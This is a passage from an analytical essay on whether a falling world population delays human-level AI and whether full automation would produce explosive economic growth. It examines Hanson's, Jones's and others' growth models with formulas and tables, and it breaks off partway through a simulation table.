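The premise that population will fall has wide support. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that population scientists expect the world's population to begin shrinking within the lifetimes of today's children, and warn that the decline may be fast. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant. They fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries and territories, separating a shared trend from national ones. They found that 219 of the national trends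 point downwards and none is levelling off.

Population keeps growing for a while after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The two economists project a peak of about 9 billion people around 2056, according to CHIP's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), a Polish press report on the paper. The United Nations' central projection is a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

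### How much innovation is left

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how much innovation the world can expect before the pause. He assumes that the economy grows at its usual rate until some date and shrinks at a constant rate forever after that. He then works out how long an economy that starts at the same size and keeps growing would take to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. Because he assumes innovation is proportional to output, equal total output means equal innovation.

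Let both economies start with an output of 1 a year. If the growing economy doubles every *D* years, its output after *t* years is 2^(*t*/*D*), and its total output over *T* years is (*D*/ln 2)(2^(*T*/*D*) − 1). If the shrinking economy halves every *H* years, its output after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*H*), and its total over all future time is *H*/ln 2. Setting the two totals equal gives 2^(*T*/*D*) = 1 + *H*/*D*, and therefore

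*T* = *D* log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

Hanson assumed the decline would start in thirty years and set *D* at 23.9 years, roughly the doubling time of the world economy since 1980. He used the fall in population to approximate the fall in output. The table gives his three cases, and its last column shows how much innovation would have arrived by ninety calendar years from now, sixty years into the decline.

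| Children per woman | Halving time *H* | Innovation after the peak | Total from now | Total after 90 calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth | 53 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth | 61 years' worth |

(Hanson gives 1.68 children for the slowest decline, but the other two rows imply a replacement rate of 2.1, and at that rate a halving time of 120 years corresponds to 1.77.)

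Each total is the number of years that a world growing at the familiar pace would take to produce the same amount of innovation. In the middle case, the world has produced 58 years' worth after 90 calendar years and 67 after 150, and the total approaches 73 without ever reaching it. Hanson's date for this case, about 2097, is when a steadily growing world would reach 73.

The choice of doubling time makes little difference. With *D* at 20 years, which fits growth since 1961, the middle case falls from 73 to 70. The starting date matters much more, because each year of delay adds another year's worth to the total. If the decline begins in the mid-2080s, when the United Nations expects population to peak, the middle case rises to about 102, slightly above the century that Hanson treats as the maximum.

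### A forecast with two peaks

If human-level AI needs less innovation than the total in the table, it arrives before the decline or during its earlier part. If it needs more, it cannot arrive until the economy recovers, perhaps many centuries later. The forecast therefore has two peaks, separated by a long period in which arrival is unlikely. Hanson gives the later peak more weight, because he thinks that reaching human-level AI before the pause would be "quite a challenge", and *Turn the Ship* mentions it only among the "off chances".

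A single median describes such a forecast badly, because a small change in the odds can move it by centuries. A forecaster who gives a 55 per cent chance that AI needs less innovation than the limit has a median date before the pause or early in it. If she lowers the chance to 45 per cent, her median moves past the pause, perhaps to the 2400s. Hanson gave Return an even-odds date of 2150, apparently before he wrote about the pause, and that date now falls in the trough. With a sixty-year halving time and a peak in 2056, the economy in 2150 would be a third of its peak size. The "60-90 years" listed in the topics of his podcast interview matches the range in the table, so it may refer to this deadline and not to a forecast of when AI will arrive.

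The argument does not affect short forecasts. Full automation comes before the decline begins if it takes thirty years of ordinary innovation, but if it takes the two to four centuries that Hanson has estimated for ordinary software, it misses the deadline in all three cases. A falling population can thus lengthen a wait of a century and a half to many centuries, but it is no reason to think that AI is far away to begin with.

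### Growth models with a shrinking population

Economists have reached similar results with standard growth models. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) assumes that population, *N*, falls at a constant rate η. Output is *A*^σ*N*, where *A* is the stock of ideas and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. In the paper's first model, *A* grows at a rate proportional to *N*, so growth slows as the population shrinks. Income per person levels off at exp(*g*/η) times its starting level, where *g* is its initial growth rate. If *g* and η are both 1 per cent a year, income per person ends up 2.7 times as high as it began, while the population keeps shrinking. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

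His second model also assumes that ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of *A* is now proportional to *N*^λ · *A*^(−β), where λ sets how much additional people add to the search and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With values of β from case studies of research productivity, income stalls at only 1.6 to 1.9 times its starting level.

When λ is 1, this second result has the same form as Hanson's formula. In both, the innovation still to come equals what the initial pace would produce in (1/*r*) ln(1 + *r*/η) years. For Hanson, *r* is the growth rate of the economy, 2.9 per cent a year. For Jones, it is β times the growth rate of ideas, which comes to 3 per cent. If population falls by 1 per cent a year (η = 0.01), the formula gives 47 years' worth of innovation with Hanson's numbers and 46 with Jones's. Jones's first model gives 100, so the deadline could be much less strict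 if ideas are not getting harder to find.

Both of Jones's models leave out machines that do research and assume that population never stops falling. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick focus on fertility and find nothing in an economy that pushes it back to 2.1 births per woman. The main economic consequence they draw is slow growth rather than a halt.

Hanson uses population as a stand-in for the economy, which probably makes his deadline too early. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* points out that total output can keep growing while population falls, provided that productivity rises faster than employment declines. Suppose income per person is growing at 2 per cent a year when population peaks, and population then halves every sixty years. Total output peaks about 47 years after population in Jones's first model, and about ten years after it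 in his second. Hanson accepts that the two peaks may not coincide, but doubts that such refinements would change his answer much.

### Whether fewer people means fewer ideas

A shrinking world could put a larger share of its people into research, whereas Jones's models treat everyone as a potential source of ideas and Hanson counts total output. If the population halves every sixty years, a gradual tenfold rise in the share of people who do research would keep the number of researchers constant for two centuries. Progress would still slow, because the same number of researchers discover less as ideas get harder to find. In Hanson's formula, the tenfold rise increases the middle case from 73 to about 107 years' worth of progress. He is sceptical of even that gain, because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success.

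Readers of Overcoming Bias offered two historical counterexamples. The first was that the Renaissance followed the Black Death, which killed about half of Europe's people. But that population later recovered, so the case is little evidence about a population that shrinks for many generations. The second was that people innovated a great deal over the past two centuries, when there were far fewer of them than now. This is weak evidence against Hanson, since earlier inventors had easier ideas left to find.

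Modern data are a more serious challenge to the argument. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, studied seven decades of demographic change and found that countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, with no loss of total output. Countries and regions with fewer births also had more labour-saving patents. The economists argue that a scarcity of young workers leads firms to develop technology that replaces them. They compared countries' military and civilian deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young people from that of having a smaller population, and concluded that the loss of younger people explained the results.

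These comparisons cannot show what happens when the whole world's population shrinks, because a country with few births can still use ideas from everywhere else. Jones makes the related point that the relevant population is the combined population of all countries that create ideas. But the patents are directly relevant to automation. Even if a smaller world innovates less overall, it may put more of its effort into replacing workers, and full automation could then need fewer years' worth of general innovation than Hanson's accounting suggests.

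Poorer countries could also supply researchers the world now lacks. Jones, quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, asks how many talented people never did research because China and India were underdeveloped or because women faced barriers. Hanson expects less innovation from Africa, the last region with high fertility, but that could change if African incomes and universities catch up. Pritchett (2026), in *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces*, expects the working-age population to fall in China, the former Soviet Union and the richest countries, and to grow by less than 30 per cent by 2050 in the other major developing regions outside Africa. The supply is large but temporary, because fertility is now falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries and has dropped below one child per woman in Thailand.

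### Whether population recovers

Hanson expects the recovery to come from insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. Women in Israel's ultraorthodox community have had more than seven children on average in recent decades, which Jones mentions as a reason to take selection seriously in a broader study. Selection is slow when the group starts small. A group of one million that doubles every 25 years would reach a billion in 250 years and eight billion in 325, roughly the length of the pause Hanson describes.

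That arithmetic holds only if children stay in the group. A commenter on Overcoming Bias recalled that more than 90 per cent of Amish children now stay, and that the share has been rising, but nobody knows whether this would hold for a group of hundreds of millions. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect very religious societies to sustain about 1.8 children per woman, which is below replacement, though they accept that a changing mix of groups within the population could alter the outlook. Even if selection restored the population, innovation might not recover. Hanson thinks these groups succeed partly because they lose little by resisting new technology when there is hardly any, and their descendants may keep resisting it.

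### AI that does part of the research

Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would prevent the pause, since machines would replace the missing people. Less capable AI might also be enough. Suppose AI does half of researchers' work, so that each researcher gets twice as much done. If innovation depends on research effort, this has the same effect in Hanson's formula as doubling *H*, and the middle case rises from 73 to 92 years' worth. If AI does nine-tenths of the work from the start of the decline, the total is 142. The total has no limit if AI keeps raising each researcher's output by at least 1.2 per cent a year, because research effort then never falls.

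Weak links could stop that improvement. In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Benjamin Jones argued that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth. If a tenth of research work needs people, even infinitely fast machines cannot make a researcher more than ten times as productive. He also observed that decades of exponential progress in computing had not made the economy grow faster. The growth rate in Hanson's formula already includes computers' past help to researchers, so only help beyond the old trend can extend the deadline.

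AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and machines that could do all research would prevent the pause in Jones's models even if they could not do other jobs, such as nursing or plumbing. Hanson, however, ties innovation to the size of the whole economy, because people improve products by making, selling and repairing them. On his account, automating research alone would not be enough, because it would not replace the customers and workshops lost as the population shrinks.

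## The case that full automation is the singularity

Hanson expects the world economy to double every few months once machines can replace workers. He gets that figure by comparing how long it takes to build a factory with how long it takes to raise a worker. This would be a singularity in the economists' sense, a jump in the growth rate, so it would happen only if employers adopt the automation.

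### Labour from factories

In his interview with Return, Hanson observed that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything that goes into building and running a factory, the economy could double every few months today. But factories cannot make people, whose numbers take decades to double, so the supply of workers limits growth. That limit disappears once AI can do the workers' jobs and costs no more to rent than they do. Factories run by AI can then make more AI and more factories, and the economy grows as fast as factories can copy themselves. Hanson thought the world would change more in the next five years than in the previous three hundred.

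*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, puts the doubling time of physical capital at a few weeks to a few months. According to the post, extra machines are of little use without extra workers, so economies now grow mainly through innovation. The argument doesn't depend on machines improving themselves, and Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that his forecast did not depend on how fast machines become more intelligent.

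Hanson had earlier doubted that any one technology could do so much. In his 1998 essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he reasoned that people fund the best projects first and stop when the next one would earn less than the return they require, which was about 5 per cent a year. Better technology mostly adds projects that earn just enough to be funded, so growth rises slowly. Growth rises sharply only when even the worst funded project earns a very high return.

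Hanson measured how close the world was to that point by dividing the share of resources that people invest by the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. With typical attitudes to risk, growth takes off as this ratio approaches 1. He estimated that the ratio rose from 0.13 in 1750 to 0.68 in 1995. At the same average pace, it would reach 1 around 2140, which fits his forecast of a change in roughly a century and a half.

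A single technology could bring that date forward only if it raised the return on nearly every kind of investment. He wrote that even free electricity would make little difference at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Computers were getting cheaper quickly, but it still took years to train people who understood both computers and a particular business.

Machines that replace workers come closer to meeting this condition than other inventions do, because every business uses labour. Hanson pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, while farming, mining, energy and transport each account for only a small percentage of the economy. The shortage of trained people would also disappear, because a firm could train one machine intensively and copy it.

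How suddenly growth would jump depends on how similar jobs are in difficulty for a machine. Hanson compared tasks to a landscape flooded by a rising sea of machines. If many human jobs lie on a plateau, meaning they are about equally hard to automate, a small further rise floods them all. He expected a plateau if the cheapest capable machines were emulations, since a copied brain would be about as good as a person at most jobs. Full automation and the jump in growth would then come close together. For ordinary software, he used a bell curve of job difficulty, which has no plateau, so machines might master the last jobs long after growth had sped up.

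### Earlier jumps in the growth rate

Hanson argues that growth has already sped up by factors comparable to the jump from an economy that doubles over decades to one that doubles every few months. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted two curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One curve adds together several economies, each growing at its own steady rate, so the fastest eventually outgrows the others. The other also lets successive economies help or displace each other, which makes some transitions gradual and others sharp. Hanson preferred the second, which needs only three growth modes.

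| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, interacting modes |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | No such mode |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if the jump resembles an earlier one | 18 days to 4 years | 9 to 16 days |

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article gives round figures for how long the economy took to double: 900 years under farming and 15 under industry. Another jump like the last two would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, which is about as fast as Hanson thinks factories can copy themselves.

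He estimated when the next transition would come by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In IEEE Spectrum he counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so the next transition already seemed overdue. The largest animal brains had doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared, and if the industrial economy also doubled sixteen times, the transition would come in about 2075.

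These dates are uncertain. In an essay dated 1 June, Hanson put the change a century and a half away, but in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an online message dated 5 June, he wrote that it might come within fifty years or so. If full automation and the next growth mode are the same event, evidence that the mode is due by 2075 is also evidence against the view that full automation will take several centuries. Hanson warned, however, that his method was less reliable for timing than for growth rates.

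The growth rates are also uncertain, because history contains only two jumps in output. Hanson got a third by comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains, which is not output. Two or three cases are too few to show how much jumps vary, and the table shows how much the answer depends on the choice of curve. With the simple sum, the same history allows a next doubling time of four years. That would be faster growth than the world has ever had, but roughly a hundred times slower than his preferred curve predicts. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

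The early data are also poor. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so the series starts from estimates of population and assumes that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson relied on two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, one of about ten thousand people two million years ago and one of about half a million people 750,000 years ago. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a standard set of figures for 10,000 to 400 BC goes back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. It concludes that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, which would give forecasters no pattern to extend, fits the evidence at least as well as a long history of acceleration.

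The better data from recent centuries don't clearly show separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next two took 20 years and more than 20 years. That looks like a gradual speed-up followed by a slowdown. The AI researcher Paul Christiano likewise wrote in a reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that three steady modes fit the data since 1500 very badly.

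Gradual acceleration can still lead to a singularity. In another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, David Roodman, who has built a statistical model of long-run growth, described the growth rate as proportional to output raised to a power *B*. If *B* is above zero, output reaches infinity in finite time. He estimated *B* at about 0.55 since 10,000 BC. He also noted that Hanson's modes lead to a similar outcome if they continue, because a mode in which output doubles in weeks could be followed within days by one in which it doubles in seconds.

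Neither kind of curve fits the slowdown. Hanson's best smooth curve reached infinity in 2004. On his preferred curve, the world economy would have been growing by about 5.5 per cent a year in 2020 and speeding up, but it has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1980. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) doubt that productivity grows exponentially even within an era. They find that, across countries and periods, it rises by similar amounts each year, so its percentage growth rate gradually falls.

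History shows that the growth rate can rise a great deal, which is a good reason not to rule out another rise on principle. But these data don't connect the next rise with machines that replace workers. That connection depends on the factory argument, which a simple growth model can test.

### How fast an automated economy would grow

Capital has diminishing returns because labour is scarce. Suppose output *Y* is proportional to *K*^(1/3)*L*^(2/3), where *K* is capital (machines, buildings and vehicles) and *L* is labour. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent, so output per unit of capital falls by 37 per cent.

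Each year people invest a share *s* of output *Y*, and a share *d* of capital *K* wears out, so capital grows at the rate *sY*/*K* − *d*. Suppose *s* is 25 per cent, *d* is 5 per cent, and capital is initially worth three years of output. Capital grows at 3.3 per cent a year at first. As the number of machines per worker rises, *Y*/*K* falls, and growth stops once capital is 2.15 times its original size and output is only 29 per cent higher than at the start. Investing a larger share would raise the final level of output, but growth would still stop without more workers or better technology.

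Now let machines do the workers' jobs. Doubling the machines doubles the labour too, so output also doubles. The equation becomes

*Y* = *AK*,

where *A* is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Because *Y*/*K* is now constant, growth doesn't fade. Capital and output both grow at *sA* − *d* for as long as people keep investing. The table keeps *s* at 25 per cent and *d* at 5 per cent. Its growth rates compound continuously.

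| Time for capital to produce its own cost | *A* | Growth, *sA* − *d* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1/3 | 3.3% a year | 21 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 20% a year | 3.5 years |
| 3 months | 4 | 95% a year | 9 months |
| 1 month | 12 | 295% a year | 3 months |

In the first row, machines have replaced every worker, but the economy still grows at about today's rate. Automation has removed diminishing returns without making capital faster to reproduce. Explosive growth of 30 per cent a year needs an *A* of about 1.4, so capital must produce output worth its own cost in under nine months.

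Hanson's doubling time also requires people to reinvest most of what the factories make. With *A* at 4, an economy that invests a quarter of its output doubles in nine months, and one that invests everything doubles in two months. Trammell and Korinek note that the saving rate could rise or fall. Interest rates would be very high, but income would also shift from people who live on wages to people who live on capital, who currently save more.

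#### How quickly machines can reproduce

The case therefore depends on the size of *A* in an economy without workers, which nobody has observed. Hanson's figure comes from individual factories. His 1998 essay also gives a much lower figure for the whole world, where all capital, including people's skills, returned about 15 per cent a year before depreciation. At that rate, capital took nearly seven years to produce output worth its own cost.

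Part of the difference supports Hanson, since scarce labour holds down what today's capital can earn, and an automated economy wouldn't need schools or workers' housing. The rest counts against him, because a car factory's output includes the value of the steel, chips and electricity it bought from others. To copy the factory without outside help, the economy must also copy the mines, chip plants and power stations that supply it, many of which take years to pay for themselves.

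Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, try to estimate the speed directly. They describe three stages: AI directing human workers, robots doing all the physical work, and finally nanotechnology, when the amount of physical labour might double in days. They tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots would double in number in about a year, given current physical technology and plentiful AI to do the thinking. If that estimate is for robots that put all their output into making more robots, *A* is about 0.75. An economy that invested a quarter of its output would then grow by about 14 per cent a year, less than half the 30 per cent that counts as explosive. It would have to invest nearly half its output to reach that rate.

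Current growth in robot production doesn't show how fast robots could build robots, because people run the factories and output depends on customers' orders. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Production of robotic arms, at 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years.

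#### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a more cautious model than *Y* = *AK*. In this model, doubling every input less than doubles output, which would normally make growth fade. Human labour has an exponent of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. The model assumes that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Before machines can replace workers, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months.

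Most of that jump comes from falling computer prices. Once machines do all the work, the growth rate is

(*a* + 0.27*c*) / 0.23,

where *a* is the growth of general technology and *c* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The 0.27 combines the exponents of labour and computers, and the 0.23 is what remains after subtracting every exponent from 1. Halving every two years makes *c* about 0.35. If prices stopped falling, the formula would give 4.3 per cent, the same rate as before automation.

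In the model, the whole machine worker gets cheaper as quickly as a computer does, but a robot's motors and hands may not. If the price of a machine worker halved only every ten years, growth would be about 12 per cent, which would still be unprecedented for the world as a whole but not explosive.

Hanson's model also allows for jobs that customers want a person to do. If people keep a fifth of labour's original role, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. So in this model, most of the jump in growth happens even if machines never take over the last fifth of the work. Automating that last fifth would matter far more if it included weak links, tasks that hold back the whole economy when they lag.

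#### Land and consumer goods

Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would raise growth more than tenfold, even though land and other natural resources can't be made in factories. Because of this limit, investment alone can't sustain growth, and technical progress is also needed. Natural resources receive somewhat under 5 per cent of income. If their share stays at 5 per cent, output grows at the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05. When people do the work and capital receives a third of income, the divisor is two thirds. Technical progress of 1 per cent a year therefore produces output growth of 1.5 per cent before automation and 20 per cent afterwards.

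Machines might also replace people in making machines before they replace them in making things for consumers. If they do, the capital stock can still grow at *sA* − *d*. Suppose that people remain necessary for haircuts, meals and nursing, and that consumption is proportional to *K*^(1/3)*L*^(2/3), with a fixed number of workers. Consumption then grows a third as fast as capital. If capital grows by 95 per cent a year, consumption grows by about 32 per cent, so growth is explosive even though people still do many jobs. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case, because consumption would grow far more slowly if machines were poorer substitutes for people in those services. Even so, it shows that explosive growth doesn't strictly require full automation, since growth could jump once mining, construction, transport and manufacturing could run without people.

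### Machines that also do the research

So far *A* has stayed constant, so each new machine has been as good as the last. If machines also do research, then a larger economy has more researchers and *A* rises with capital. Suppose that a 1 per cent increase in capital raises *A* by φ per cent, and let *g* stand for *sA* at the start. After capital has grown by a factor of *k*, it is growing at the rate *gk*^φ − *d*. Growth now speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at the time

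*T* = (1/φ*d*) ln(*g* / (*g* − *d*)).

This happens whenever φ stays above zero and the economy is growing to begin with. If φ is zero, growth stays exponential.

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate for the economy as a whole that 1 per cent more research effort eventually raises technology by about a third of 1 per cent, which gives a rough value of one third for φ. With this value and the earlier values of *s* and *d*, an economy whose capital produces its own cost in three months reaches infinite output in about three years. With a one-year payback it takes 13 years, and with a three-year payback 55 years. The calculation assumes that research raises technology immediately, so the true dates would be later. But even the slowest of these economies, which starts out growing at 3.3 per cent a year, would accelerate sharply within a human lifetime.

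Trammell and Korinek reach a more general version of this result using λ and β from Jones's population models, where λ measures how much additional research effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If machines do the research but people still do the production, growth accelerates without limit only if λ exceeds β. The estimate for the whole economy puts λ at only a third of β. If machines do the production as well, any positive λ is enough. If land takes 5 per cent of income, λ needs to exceed only a twentieth of β.

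This is the best reason for linking the singularity to full automation rather than to automated research alone. Better technology raises output, the additional output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. As long as production needs people, their limited number weakens this loop. But the estimates vary widely between industries. In semiconductors, λ may be five times β, and if all research worked like that, the economy could accelerate without automating production.

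A variant of Hanson's own model is even more sensitive. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also considers technology that improves with production experience. Moving one percentage point of labour's role from people to machines, from 25 per cent to 24, then removes any steady growth rate, and the economy accelerates without limit. This is probably because the chosen numbers place the economy very close to a tipping point. Taken literally, the result would put the singularity near the beginning of automation, but Trammell and Korinek report that growth has not been rising even as AI spreads.

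Infinite output is impossible, so something must stop the acceleration. Ideas might run out, which would bring φ down to zero, or natural resources might become the limit. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. That leaves room for about twelve doublings of output if energy use rises in step with it. An economy that doubled every nine months would complete them in nine years. Hanson accepts that such limits exist but expects plenty of growth first. By his count, the industrial era has had fewer than twelve doublings so far.

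### Discovery or definition

Growiec and Prettner use "singularity" to mean an economy that no longer needs human input, so full automation leads to it almost by definition once firms adopt the machines. They separately argue that growth would speed up because people and machines would switch from complementing each other to competing. Society can accumulate computers and robots without limit per person, unlike human brains, so output could then grow through investment alone, at rates approaching the 20 to 30 per cent a year that they predict.

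An economy with no workers and a three-year payback meets their definition of a singularity even if it grows at only 3.3 per cent a year. Hanson's standard would not count that growth as a singularity. Trammell and Korinek also build part of the answer into a definition, by calling AI "transformative" when it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. They acknowledge that growth is then rapid unless people save almost nothing or machines reproduce slowly.

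In Hanson's sense of the singularity, the coincidence claim is a prediction that could be false even if machines met the survey definition of full automation, because undercutting wages is much easier than reproducing in months. Suppose a robot costs $500,000, does the work of a person paid $50,000 a year, and costs its owner 10 per cent of its price each year in interest and wear. It just matches the worker on cost, so any cheaper model would count towards full automation. But it takes ten years to produce work worth its price, and explosive growth requires a payback of under nine months. If the price of robots halves every two years and the value of their work stays the same, the payback falls that far in about seven and a half years, so full automation and the jump in growth might be close to a single event. If the price halves every ten years, the gap between them would be about 37 years.

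Even very fast growth would not be a singularity in Good's sense. In his intelligence explosion, machines design cleverer machines, whereas Hanson's factories could double output every few months by copying machines no cleverer than people. Automated research makes growth more like Good's explosion, because improvements lead to further improvements. But the feedback loop in the growth models also includes mines, factories and investment, and it can make an economy richer and more productive without producing a mind that surpasses every human mind.

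Vinge's sense of the singularity is even further from full automation, since he thought it meant superhuman intelligence and would make the future unpredictable. An economy that doubled every few months would be hard for people to follow, and in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expected fast machine minds to take over key positions from slow human committees. But he thought ordinary economics would still describe their world, and he used it to predict high interest rates, local production, and billions of robots a few millimetres tall paying very high rents to live in a space the size of a skyscraper.

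## The case that full automation brings no singularity

In the factory argument, growth jumps because machines replace workers everywhere, including in making more machines. Most economists who doubt the jump accept this reasoning for an economy in which machines already do everything, but they have doubts about the transition. Even a few necessary tasks that still need people are weak links that limit what the rest of the economy can produce. If the last weak links disappear slowly, growth may never rise far above its usual rate. If customers or the law permanently reserve some of these tasks for people, growth may eventually fall.

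### How weak links limit output

Suppose that an economy consists of many equally important tasks, and that its output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each:

*Y* = 1 / (the average of 1/*x*),

where *x* is the amount done of a task. The harmonic mean stays low if a sizeable share of the amounts are low. With 1 unit of one task and 1,000 units of another, the ordinary average is about 500, but the harmonic mean is just under 2.

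If *x*, the amount done of each task, is 1 for every task, output is also 1. If machines then do a share *b* of the tasks in unlimited amounts and at no cost, 1/*x* falls to zero for those tasks. The average of 1/*x* across all tasks therefore falls to 1 − *b*, and output rises to 1/(1 − *b*). Output is 10 times as high if machines take over 90 per cent of tasks, and 100 times as high if they take over 99 per cent.

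This calculation assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *b*) times as many workers as before, and the gain is squared. Output then rises 100-fold when 90 per cent of tasks are automated and 10,000-fold when 99 per cent are.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The harmonic mean has a σ of 0.5, and at lower values the weak links limit output more tightly. For any σ below 1, the gain is 1/(1 − *b*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, the gain is multiplied by a further 1/(1 − *b*).

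| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 19 times | 19,000 times |

Output stays finite in every row, even though machines do most of the work at no cost. The limit disappears only when the last task is automated. The table also shows how much output depends on whether a laid-off translator can become an electrician. Economists on the two sides tend to make different assumptions about this.

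To illustrate weak links, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that workers stay in their current tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer if σ is 0.5. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they value at a third of output, would add 50 per cent if σ is 0.5 and 18 per cent if σ is 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides, instead assume that all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5 and people still doing a tenth of tasks, they get the 100-fold gain in the table.

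The two pairs also use different values for σ. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. The lower figure is consistent with those studies because firms in Jones and Tonetti's model can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

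### Steady growth on the way to full automation

Weak links can explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones find that output grows at a steady rate in a model economy that automates a constant share of its *remaining* tasks each year. In the harmonic-mean case, with workers free to move, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives long-run growth of about 2 per cent a year. Machines would do 90 per cent of all tasks after about 230 years and 99 per cent after about 460, and growth would still be about 2 per cent.

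Workers in this economy have less and less to do, but they still earn about two thirds of all income. Goods that machines make get cheaper, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the tasks that still need people become relatively expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Computers show the same effect. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk in May, Charles Jones (2026) put the number of transistors in his pocket at 100 million times what it would have been in the early 1970s. Yet information technology accounts for only a few per cent of American GDP, because its prices have fallen so fast.

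Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines therefore took over a nearly constant share of the remaining tasks each year, averaging 1.6 per cent from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 per cent from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7 per cent from 2000 to 2023. At that pace, people would still be doing 1 per cent of the tasks in the 2190s.

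These figures warrant caution because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points, and much of their account of the past would be weaker.

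Jones also describes a "business as usual" scenario. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet each changed the economy, but American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Growth might have slowed without them, and AI may be the next invention to keep it going. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that machines able to do everything would let an economy produce labour by investing, which none of those inventions did. Their reply is convincing for an economy that is fully or almost fully automated. Until then, AI resembles electricity in that it makes some tasks cheap and leaves others to people.

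On the steady path modelled by Aghion and colleagues, the economy approaches full automation but never reaches it. If the last task is automated at some date, the model needs another assumption about the years just before that date.

### How slowly growth could explode

Jones and Tonetti simulate what could happen in those years. In their model, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for research that improves machines and leads to more automation. In the slow simulation, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have in American business since 1950. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The table gives the results from the paper's 29 March 2026 version.

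| | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
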